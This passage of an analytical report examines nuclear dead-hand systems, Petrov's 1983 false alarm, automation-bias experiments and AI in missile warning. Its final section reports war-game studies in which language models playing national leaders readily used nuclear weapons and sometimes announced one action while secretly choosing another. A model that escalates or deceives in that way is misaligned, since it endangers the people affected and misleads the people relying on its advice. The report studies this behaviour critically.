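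|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Expected risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make people feel more threatened by Russia and more supportive of military spending and of keeping British nuclear weapons. It did not, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat had already raised those feelings close to their limit.

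The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent whichever version they read, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, because nobody can bargain with a computer, and so chose the safer course. The MPs might also have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations came after the results, and the experiment doesn't test either.

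The effect on MPs is also small, since nine percentage points of 117 MPs is about ten people. *Out of the Loop Again* reports that all the MPs first read a vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear use. On a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing the line, making the threat explicit moved the average by 0.39 points, and automating it added 0.18. Most of the movement therefore came from making the threat explicit, which any government can do without building a dead hand.

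The findings are also limited because the survey covered only one imagined crisis in one country, and answering a survey is very different from deciding while missiles are ready to launch. Telling respondents that intelligence had confirmed the system also removed the hardest part of making such a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) concede in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a real government would struggle to prove that it had automated anything. It wouldn't show its code to an enemy who might find a weakness there, and it would have good reason to bluff.

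A bluff might still work, for the reason Schelling gave. If the target thinks nuclear war would be a thousand times worse than abandoning Estonia, then a rise of more than 0.1 percentage points in the chance of war is enough to outweigh Estonia. The target can therefore doubt the claim and still back down, as long as it can't dismiss the claim entirely. Even the public's fear of accidents could help the side making the threat, because the risk of the machine going off by mistake gives the target another reason to back away quickly.

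The system in the experiment differs from an ordinary dead hand because it fires while the leader is alive, and in response to conventional aircraft and missiles. Perimeter, as its builders described it, couldn't be used to make this threat because it responds only to a nuclear attack. But a government that had built the sensors, software and launch links for a defensive system would have much of what it needed for a coercive one. It would have to change the launch conditions, and outsiders might not be able to tell that it had.

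Those conditions would also be far easier to meet by accident. Nuclear explosions on home soil are unknown in peacetime, and false readings of them are rare. But a war in Estonia would put many aircraft and missiles in the air, and Russian radars would have to distinguish NATO's from everyone else's without a mistake.

Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend that anyone build such a system, and they say NATO countries should avoid it. They mainly advise nuclear-armed states to strengthen their second-strike forces, so that fewer governments fear decapitation and turn to automation for protection. That would weaken the defensive motive but do less about the coercive one, because a state that wants to frighten off its neighbour's allies can be tempted by automation even when its own retaliation is secure.

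## What a human in the loop adds and where humans fail

A British submarine captain with a sealed letter is a human in the loop, because his missiles launch only if he decides to fire them. So is the officer in Perimeter's bunker, if Yarynich was right that the crew can refuse. People who want to keep a human in such a position usually cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged a missile warning to be false in September 1983. He deserves credit, but his story is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had asked him to launch anything.

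### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Petrov was a lieutenant colonel and engineer in the Soviet Air Defence Forces. That night he was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the new Oko warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the computers reported that an intercontinental missile was on its way from the United States, and later they reported four more.

No missiles had been launched. A rare alignment of sunlight, high cloud and the satellites' elongated orbits had caused the system to register reflected sunlight as launches. Engineers later reduced the problem by comparing the data with that from a geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator and views the same area from another angle.

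The alarm came when relations between Moscow and Washington were terrible and Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack. Less than four weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard.

Petrov later gave several reasons for his doubts. He had learned to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made no sense to him. He also thought the satellite system was too new to trust. And the ground radars had detected nothing, even after several minutes.

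Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm weren't equally good. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence, because Soviet radars couldn't detect missiles beyond the horizon and would have shown nothing in the first minutes even if the attack were real. The small number of missiles was much better evidence, but only on the assumption that the Americans would begin with a large strike. Russian officers in 1995 took a single rocket seriously because one warhead might have been meant to blind them before a larger strike, and Petrov's reasoning would have failed against an attack that began that way.

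Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he called his superiors two minutes later and said the alarm was false and the computer had failed. In some other accounts, he dismissed the first missile alert without notifying them. His superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for not keeping the log properly. He never got a reward, and he believed that giving him one would have meant punishing the influential people who had built the system.

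### Whether a different report would have started a war

In the popular version, which NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* repeats, Petrov had a gut feeling, ignored protocol and may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a Russian article, tries to refute this. It relies on Vasily Lata, a retired general, who said the satellites were still being tested and didn't yet feed into the control system. The article adds that Petrov's duty was only to report the alarm, while a higher warning centre was responsible for checking it against other sensors.

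According to the article, Petrov's story also changed between interviews. In some, he said he had been forbidden to use reports from the soldiers watching the monitors, but in others he said the lack of confirmation from those soldiers helped him decide.

PIR Center's main point, that Petrov had no power to launch, is correct, but its account is hostile to him and some of its claims are hard to believe. It says the army discharged him for disclosing the incident, but also that the first public mention came in 1993 from Yuri Votintsev, a retired commander. It calls the alarm "an ordinary routine moment", although the defence minister reportedly spoke sternly about it to the system's chief designer.

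Podvig thinks Petrov made a good call under stress, but he counts at least three levels of command above the satellite centre: the warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. The computer automatically sent serious alarms up this chain, so Petrov's superiors could already see the alarm when he gave them his assessment. Podvig is certain that someone would have recognised it as false. Even if nobody had, he argues, the General Staff would have issued only a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

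Blair disagreed. He thought Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had heard that an attack was under way and had a couple of minutes to decide. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB counter-intelligence chief, worried that they might have reasoned, "The Americans may attack, so we better attack first."

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each of the three higher levels had a one in five chance of missing the error. If they judged independently, all three would miss it one time in 125. But they would all have been looking at the same satellite data, and a confident report from Petrov might have influenced them, so the true chance was presumably higher. Even if all three had missed the error, the leaders would still have had to decide to fire before anything exploded.

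Podvig's account is probably closer to the truth, because it describes how the Soviet forces were organised, while Blair's conclusion depends on how leaders would have behaved when frightened. A different report from Petrov would probably not have led to a launch, but it would have increased the danger that night by an unknown amount.

If Podvig is right that the Soviet Union would have waited for explosions before launching, this made it safer against false missile warnings but more dependent on identifying explosions correctly. A meteoroid burst shortly after a false missile warning would have looked like the confirmation the General Staff was waiting for. This coincidence is extremely unlikely, but some of the checks that protected Moscow from Petrov's false alarm would not have helped if it had happened.

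### What a person can contribute

Petrov knew how the Americans were likely to attack, which the satellite data didn't show. This kind of outside knowledge is the best argument for keeping a human in the loop. In a meteoroid strike, it might include a phone call from someone who saw a fireball, or the fact that no diplomat or spy had reported preparations for war. A machine can use such information only if its designers have given it a way to receive it, though a person in a sealed room also depends largely on the channels provided.

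Petrov also suspected that the computer was wrong without knowing what had caused the error. Software follows its rules even in situations its programmers didn't foresee, whereas a person may notice that something is odd. An officer who had never heard of airbursts might still find it strange that a reported nuclear explosion had shaken nothing in his bunker. This advantage shrinks once engineers know about a problem. They can require a radiation reading, for example, which would reject a meteoroid more reliably than an officer's hunch. The human is then mostly useful for catching problems the engineers haven't foreseen.

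People also hesitate, which gives other evidence time to arrive. Suppose an officer thinks that an attack and a natural explosion are equally likely, and that 95 per cent of real attacks would produce another explosion within ten minutes. If ten minutes pass without one, the chance that he is under attack falls from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. Waiting is especially useful after a meteoroid explosion because a second one is very unlikely to follow. A timer could impose the same delay, and Perimeter reportedly has one. But a person can also add an unplanned pause, or extend a planned one when something seems wrong.

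Many people hope that an officer would refuse to kill millions of strangers. This reluctance would help if a meteoroid strike set off a false alarm, but it would lead the officer to refuse in a real attack too.

People are also less reluctant to use nuclear weapons than one might hope. In a 2017 study, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on civilians would save 20,000 American troops. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, around 56 per cent would approve a strike that killed 100,000 Iranians, and around 48 per cent would approve one that killed two million.

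*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) extended this experiment to 2,957 American adults. They read about a ground war that the United States was expected to win, and chose between continuing it and dropping a nuclear bomb. The number of American troops who would die if the war continued varied by group from 100 to 40,000, and one group was given no number. The bomb would kill either 100,000 or two million civilians. Support for using the bomb rose with the number of troops at risk, even among people who otherwise opposed nuclear weapons, and was higher among people who favoured harsh punishment in domestic politics.

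These were paid volunteers in an online survey, and they were asked about starting a nuclear war, not about retaliating for an attack. A Perimeter officer would believe that his capital had just been destroyed. He might well be angrier than any of the volunteers, but he would also know that his decision would have real consequences.

The last argument for a human in the loop is that a person can be blamed for a launch, and knowing this may make him check once more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful inaction. An officer who must turn a key to launch therefore has a reason to hold back when he is unsure. If the launch goes ahead unless he stops it, the same tendency favours letting it proceed. Barrett's fault tree leaves open which arrangement Perimeter uses.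 If a meteoroid strike caused a false signal, this difference could determine whether the missiles were launched.

Fear of blame is a limited safeguard. An officer who thinks his country has been destroyed may not expect anyone to be left to hold him to account. He may also feel that the leaders who switched the system on, or the engineers who built it, have already made the decision for him.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

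Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence or one's own judgement contradicts it. An officer with a strong bias of this kind adds little, because he approves whatever the system reports. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement.

Michael Horowitz, a critic of the American dead-hand proposal, co-wrote *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds. In each, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden.

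After most of the real rounds, an adviser gave an opinion and the participant could switch answers. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished testing and training, and whether the opinion was right. Some rounds had no adviser.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they got advice. In a statistical model that held other characteristics constant, people with the least background in AI switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with a little more background, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

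Skill also affected how often people changed their answers on the AI's advice. Those who had got every practice round right did so about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

Switching isn't always a mistake, however, since the adviser was often right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5, and somebody who can't tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to listen to an adviser. The study is better evidence about who takes advice than about how often people trust a machine when they shouldn't.

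The 2026 study comes closer to answering that question. Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
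|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, estimated share when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second row, which adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, is the most relevant to a false alarm. When the machine was wrong, the cadets followed it less than half as often as the public did, but still about one time in twelve.

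The bottom row needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues describe it as algorithm aversion and say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the public's results cover 1,592 rounds, which is about as many as the experiment would produce without that selection. With 702 people doing five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there would be about 1,560. The figures therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice may have kept an answer that was already right.

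It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Their training in military decisions and AI is the study's preferred explanation, but it isn't presented as proven. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, and they took the test three years later. Adjusting for practice scores makes skill a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out every difference between volunteers at a military academy and young people in nine countries.

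A Perimeter officer is in a worse position than the cadets, because he may have nothing to compare the machine's output with. He might also trust the system more because he had never seen it fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Perimeter has never had to identify a real nuclear attack, but decades of successful drills could give its crew the same confidence.

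### Patriot and the Vincennes

Real weapons crews have made both kinds of mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Patriot is supposed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and incoming missiles. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and its system for identifying friendly aircraft.

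People were at the controls, but established practice favoured the automated settings, so their presence did not stop the error. A crew that believes a missile is coming towards it also has very little time to question the computer, and may die if the computer is right. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, so automation bias alone is too simple an explanation.

Patriot's sensors detected a real object, but the system misclassified it. A dead hand might make a similar mistake about a meteoroid. Patriot's crews, however, had other units around them and were fighting in a war where friendly aircraft were constantly in the air. Perimeter's crew would have fewer ways to discover the error.

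Humans can also make a fatal mistake by overruling a computer that is right. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and decided the aircraft was hostile.

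A human in the loop can add errors as well as remove them. With a dead hand, the danger would be that an officer launches when the system has not registered an attack. Perimeter might prevent this by withholding the launch codes until its conditions are met. The crew could then block a launch but not start one, as in Yarynich's account.

### Fifteen minutes as president

A leader who distrusts the machine could still have so little time that his judgement is nearly useless. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built a virtual-reality simulation to study this. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the American president's identification codes.

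In a simulation described in IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the participant wears a headset and plays the US president. Warning systems report that nuclear missiles are heading for the United States, and the president has 15 minutes to respond. The retaliatory options would kill between 5 and 45 million people. The simulation ends when a military aide shows the president the codes for ordering a launch, so the participant does not learn what happens next.

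Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. They collected the data from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which supported the project. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the participants' actions and of the interviews afterwards in *Nuclear Biscuit*.

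Most participants retaliated; "only very few decided not to respond", Kütt says in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*. Weiner said participants felt they were deciding under uncertainty. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the researchers concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally during an incoming strike.

"Very few" is not a precise rate, and launching in the simulation wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the participants didn't know whether the attack was real. Students and policy professionals also lack a president's experience and advisers, and nobody dies in a simulation. Even so, most participants chose to retaliate although they knew they were in no danger, which counts against expecting a human to hold back by instinct.

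The way advisers present the choices may explain part of this. Weiner later ran a survey experiment in which some people saw only strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an explicit option not to launch. Scientific American reports that more people declined to launch when that option was listed, including many who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. In Weiner's interpretation, they had wanted to refuse all along but didn't think of it under pressure.

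*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* found a related effect. Participants first chose between the ground war and one bomb, and later saw the war and both bombs together. Scientific American reports that people who had first rejected a strike often chose the smaller bomb once they could compare it with the larger one, which made the same small bomb look merciful.

A dead hand could avoid some of these problems because its crew may have an hour to decide instead of a few minutes. But the extra time doesn't help much if the officer's only instructions are a checklist that ends in a launch.

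### Procedures and alarms that people cause

Nuclear forces train people to follow procedures exactly because a launch officer who improvises is dangerous, and because the threat of retaliation is weaker if officers might not carry it out. The same training discourages the independent judgement that people admire in Petrov. According to PIR Center, assessing the alarm wasn't his job. An organisation that trains its officers to complete a checklist can't count on one of them to question it when an alarm is false. Reprimanding Petrov over his paperwork also discourages other officers from using their judgement as he did.

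People also cause false alarms. The Hawaii missile alert of 13 January 2018 went out because a worker mistook a drill for a real attack, although no sensor had detected anything. The software asked him to confirm that he wanted to send the alert, which could have caught an accidental click, but he believed that missiles were coming and confirmed it.

Hawaii's false missile alert went to the public instead of a missile crew, so one click could not have started a nuclear war. But it is a warning about how designers use people as safeguards. Asking someone to confirm a decision adds almost nothing if he has learned nothing new since he made it. A second person who had heard that it was a drill could have caught the mistake.

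Perimeter similarly depends on people at its first step, because the high command has to switch it on. Leaders who mistook a military exercise for preparations for an attack could activate it in good faith and by the correct procedure. If an explosion and a communications failure followed, the officers in the bunker would know that their leaders had expected an attack and would find it easier to believe that one had happened.

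### The officer in Perimeter's bunker

Petrov had a stream of data, colleagues at their monitors, a working telephone and several levels of command above him. The Perimeter officer may see only two indicators, one showing that nuclear weapons have exploded and the other that the links to the General Staff are down.

He also can't use Petrov's best argument, which was that five missiles seemed too few for an American first strike. A decapitation strike might well look like a single explosion in Moscow followed by silence. The system was built for that case, and his training has presumably prepared him for it.

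The officer becomes involved only after the system has registered that its conditions are met. He never sees the thousands of harmless readings it filtered out, so he cannot tell how often it comes close to a mistake. Every signal that reaches him indicates a nuclear attack. His agreement therefore confirms only what the panel displays and adds no separate evidence of what has happened in Moscow.

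In a meteoroid strike, the officer in the bunker might still notice that some signs of an attack were missing, such as a shock through the floor or further explosions. But he would have to know what their absence means, and nobody outside Russia knows whether his training covers meteoroids.

### What makes human control effective

A useful way to judge an operator is to compare how often he would launch on a false signal with how often he would launch after a real attack. The figures here are invented:

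| Operator | Launches on a false signal | Launches after a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Approves whatever the panel shows | 100% | 100% |
| Refuses half the time, with no other information | 50% | 50% |
| Checks independent evidence first | 2% | 90% |

The first operator is a formality. The second prevents half of the mistaken launches, but only because he is just as likely to refuse after a real attack. With the third, mistaken launches are 25 times rarer than with the second, and he is also more likely to retaliate when his leaders wanted him to. Better information can therefore improve both safety and deterrence, which reluctance alone can't do.

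The information a person uses to check an alarm has to come through different sensors, computers and cables from the alarm itself. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best designs against automation bias encourage people to question a machine's output and verify it themselves. A dead-hand bunker could have separate readings of light, pressure, ground shock and radiation, a map of where the explosions were, and a civilian radio. However, an attack may destroy any of these extra channels, and an enemy may feed them false information.

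An operator needs both information and enough time to use it. Under launch on warning, the president has some evidence from radars but only minutes to consider it. Perimeter's crew may have plenty of time but no evidence to examine.

He also needs authority to refuse. A rule that lets him say no is of little use if he expects punishment for it, or if another officer can launch without him. The organisation has to teach its officers that refusing a doubtful launch is part of the job, and practise it in drills where the correct answer is to do nothing. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, recommends putting "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. It also recommends independent challenges to a decision and deliberate "friction" to slow it down. These proposals are for leaders, but most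 would suit a bunker crew just as well.

Finally, the system should not launch if the operator does nothing. He may faint, freeze, argue with a colleague or die of a heart attack, and none of these is a decision to start a nuclear war. This default weakens deterrence, because an attack that disabled the crew would also prevent retaliation. A second crew elsewhere would reduce that problem without automating the decision.

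| Condition | Petrov in 1983 | American president on warning | Perimeter crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Some knowledge of American plans and of the system's faults | Radar data, if it arrives in time | Possibly none |
| Time | A few minutes, with others deciding after him | About seven minutes in Blair's schedule | Up to an hour |
| Authority to refuse | Could call the alarm false but had no control over a launch | Full | Full in Yarynich's account, but disputed |
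| If the person does nothing | The alarm goes up the chain anyway | No launch | Unknown |

The president meets more of these conditions than the bunker crew does, yet most people who played the president in virtual reality chose to fire, so even good conditions don't guarantee a good decision. Without them, however, a government can truthfully say that a human makes the final decision even though that human has no way to tell a nuclear explosion from a meteoroid strike.

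## AI in nuclear warning and command, and the pledges of human control

Most nuclear-armed governments have begun to say that humans will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, as their armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI). One AI program might sort sensor signals, another might combine intelligence and suggest options, and a third might decide to launch. Only the third would replace the officer in the bunker, but the other two can affect what he believes is happening.

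| Use of AI | What is publicly known in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sorting sensor signals | In American service, according to a contractor |
| Combining intelligence and suggesting options | The Pentagon is seeking software for missile threats in general |
| Deciding to launch | A few American writers have proposed it, but no government has announced such a system |

Nearly all the public evidence is American. Russia and China may be using AI in any of these ways without saying so.

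### Sorting missiles from false tracks

According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), American warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the results. Newer software is meant to reduce how much they have to look at.

One such project won an ideas competition at the US Space Force, which operates the American warning satellites. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply only about five real events a month. That seems low for a time when Russia was firing missiles at Ukraine, so the two figures may not measure the same things.

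The software learns from operators' data logs. It uses dozens of features of each track, such as speed, altitude and motion, to classify the track as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it removed 80 per cent of the false ones and discarded no real events. Operators would still face about 240 false alarms for every real event.

The perfect score on real events is less reassuring than it sounds. If software handles n real events without missing one, its true miss rate could still be as high as about

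3 ÷ n

because at that rate a clean run would happen by luck about one time in twenty. Sodders doesn't say how many of the trial's tracks were real. If the share matched the everyday one, there were only about 83, and the software could be missing up to 3.6 per cent of real launches. The testers may well have included more real launches from older records, which would lower that limit.

It is also unclear whether operators would still see the tracks that the software rejects. If they don't, they can't correct a mistaken rejection. Sodders describes fewer false events reaching the operators, which suggests that the software hides some of them. But John Stengel, a manager at Northrop Grumman, which is developing the software, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would flag a track as doubtful and still present it to the operator.

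The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by early 2025. There seems to be no public confirmation that it did, and in November 2026 Agahi was still describing what the software could do "if successful".

A larger project entered service in September 2025, when a Space Force squadron in Colorado accepted new software for processing data from the warning satellites, as part of a programme called FORGE. In its announcement, Space Operations Command (2025) describes the software as faster, more accurate and better protected against cyberattack, and doesn't mention AI. SciTec (2025), which built it, claims "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning machine learning at every stage of the processing. SciTec was promoting a product, and it doesn't explain which judgements rely on machine learning. American missile warning therefore probably uses some machine learning today, but outsiders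 can't tell how much depends on it.

According to SciTec, the software makes the system much more sensitive, so it can detect stealthier missiles sooner. Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors also produce more false tracks. Better detection may therefore increase the need for software that filters the results.

### Combining intelligence and suggesting options

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the engine would combine live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence into one constantly updated account of missile and space threats. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within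 two.

The software should also identify threats and their source when objects are close together or the data is degraded, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026). A commander could expect degraded sensor data after an attack or during heavy jamming, and a wrong answer would be hardest to notice under those conditions.

The request is for alerts that carry a confidence score and can go to an analyst, to a person who only supervises, or into "automated workflows", and for direct connections to other machines that would "drive" automated command and control. The published descriptions concern missile defence and space threats in general and don't mention nuclear launch. Proposals were due on 24 September, so the Pentagon doesn't yet have this system.

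Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, said in a 2026 speech reported in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst noticed them. He said it could also provide tools for supporting decisions and quickly modelling missions, but would not replace humans for key decisions. He added that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technologies into use.

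Earlier notice of an enemy's preparations could give a president hours to think instead of minutes. But preparations for war are harder to recognise than missiles, because an exercise can look like mobilisation. A program that warned too readily could help create the kind of one-sided crisis in which Russia might switch on Perimeter.

Agahi argues that the risk is already visible in conventional war. In the 2026 war with Iran, the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets much faster. She warns about relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them, citing a strike on 28 February that killed more than 150 people, most of them children, at an elementary school in Minab.

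The dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin want for the United States is still only a proposal. Perimeter's launch conditions, as publicly described, don't require machine learning. Russia could have added it during an upgrade without changing who makes the final decision.

### How software could tell an airburst from a bomb

A learned classifier is a program that learns to sort data into categories from examples people have already labelled. To train one to tell meteoroid airbursts from nuclear explosions, engineers would give it measurements of known examples of each. These might include the timing of the flash, the height and movement of its source, and any pressure and radiation readings.

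A simple classifier multiplies each measurement x by a weight w, adds the results to a constant b, and turns the total z into a probability:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

P(nuclear) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A weighted sum of 0 gives a bomb probability of 0.5, and a sum of 3 gives about 0.95. During training, the program changes the weights until known bombs get probabilities near 1 and known fireballs get probabilities near 0. Larger classifiers use many layers of these sums but learn in a similar way.

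A classifier has an advantage over a fixed rule because it can combine several weak clues. If cloud hides part of a flash and one radiation sensor is broken, a rule that depends on the full flash or that sensor fails, while a classifier can rely more on height and movement. This advantage mostly disappears when the recording is clear, because the timing of the flash alone separates most bombs from fireballs, and an officer can understand why a timing test gave a particular result.

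### Why rare events defeat it

An AI system can be trained on hundreds of recorded fireballs but far fewer suitable recordings of nuclear explosions. The last nuclear test in the atmosphere was in 1980, so the real examples come from old instruments and remote test sites. For a nuclear missile attack, the only training data would be simulations, which is the problem Horowitz raised about an American dead hand.

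The accuracy of such a program is also hard to measure. Software that always answered "no attack" would have been right every day since the first warning radars went into service, but it would be useless. Testing a program on recorded fireballs is better, but there are still few records. By the same 3 ÷ n rule, a classifier that correctly labelled all 300 fireballs in a test could still be getting 1 in 100 wrong. Worden's count is about 30 satellite-detected bursts a year, so that error rate would produce a false report of a nuclear explosion roughly every three years.

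The case that matters most may also look unlike anything in the records. Bursts the size of Chelyabinsk are so rare that the records would include one or two at most, and none over a capital city during a crisis, with sensors jammed and satellites missing. Stengel acknowledged a similar problem with missiles when he told C4ISRNET that developers have to add each country's new or modified weapons to the training scenarios so that the system can recognize them. Developers can do that only after they learn that a weapon exists.

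A classifier can also report high certainty about an unfamiliar event. In the formula above, the probability depends on how far the total lies from zero, and an unfamiliar event can push the total a long way. If the training examples all gave totals between −3 and 3, the program's certainty about them never exceeded 95 per cent. An unfamiliar event with a total of 10 would get 99.995 per cent. An officer might take that score as overwhelming evidence, when it is so high because the event is far outside the range of the training examples.

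An enemy could exploit these weaknesses. Correll warned that adversaries use jamming and deception against sensors, and try to compromise hardware and software to "shape, deny or delay decision-making at critical moments". An opponent who learned which features a classifier relied on could make a missile look harmless, or fake an attack to provoke a reaction. A system that handled every natural fireball correctly might still fail against deliberate deception.

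These limits apply less to software that looks for broken equipment. Agahi suggests that AI could check sensor readings for unusual patterns that indicate a malfunction. This needs only records of normal operation, which are plentiful. In June 1980, such a program might have detected that the numbers on NORAD's lines were changing in a way no attack would produce. But a real attack would also look abnormal, so the program could prompt an officer to check the equipment but should never dismiss the warning on its own.

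### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Much of the recent alarm about AI and nuclear weapons concerns language models, the general-purpose software behind chatbots. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, set three of them against one another: GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each played the leader of an imaginary nuclear superpower.

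The models played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each pair played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The choices ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell it was one.

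| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached threats of a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are consistent with each model appearing 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so GPT-5.2's 14 per cent represents two cases. Payne attributes both to the accident rule, which raised an already extreme choice to the maximum, although some footnotes list them as deliberate. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

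The study also reports that 95 per cent of games involved nuclear signalling by both sides. That figure includes alerts and threats, so it isn't the rate at which the models used nuclear weapons.

No model in any game chose any of the eight available actions that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Losing models sometimes became less violent, but the most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting position.

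GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its appearances in games without a deadline and in every appearance in games with one. This matters for nuclear warning, where a missile's flight time sets the deadline. But Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' other features.

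In this game, the models didn't treat nuclear use as forbidden, and they behaved differently from one another. The results can't establish how often a real command system would recommend a strike. The models played leaders competing for territory and status, and the instructions made one of the two leaders risk-tolerant. They had no sensor data to interpret and no officials to consult. A military system would also have different instructions and would probably advise a person who could ignore it.

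A later study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), got much lower rates by asking separate questions. It used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country being advised and some of the wording. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats, and the highest rate for use was 1.9 per cent, from a version of Gemini.

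Repeated decisions account for part of the gap between the studies. Games in Payne's study averaged nearly 16 turns. If a model had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 16 turns, it would do so at least once in about 26 per cent of games. Payne observed rates of 64 to 86 per cent, and the remaining difference must come from the models, the scenarios and the way each side's moves provoked the other.

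If such a model were used as an adviser, its inconsistency might be more worrying than its aggression. Jensen and colleagues found that five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. They shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that makes the output partly random. A less random setting would probably give steadier answers, though not necessarily better ones. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The study can't establish whether this reflects a sensible reading of North Korea's position or a stereotype in the training data.

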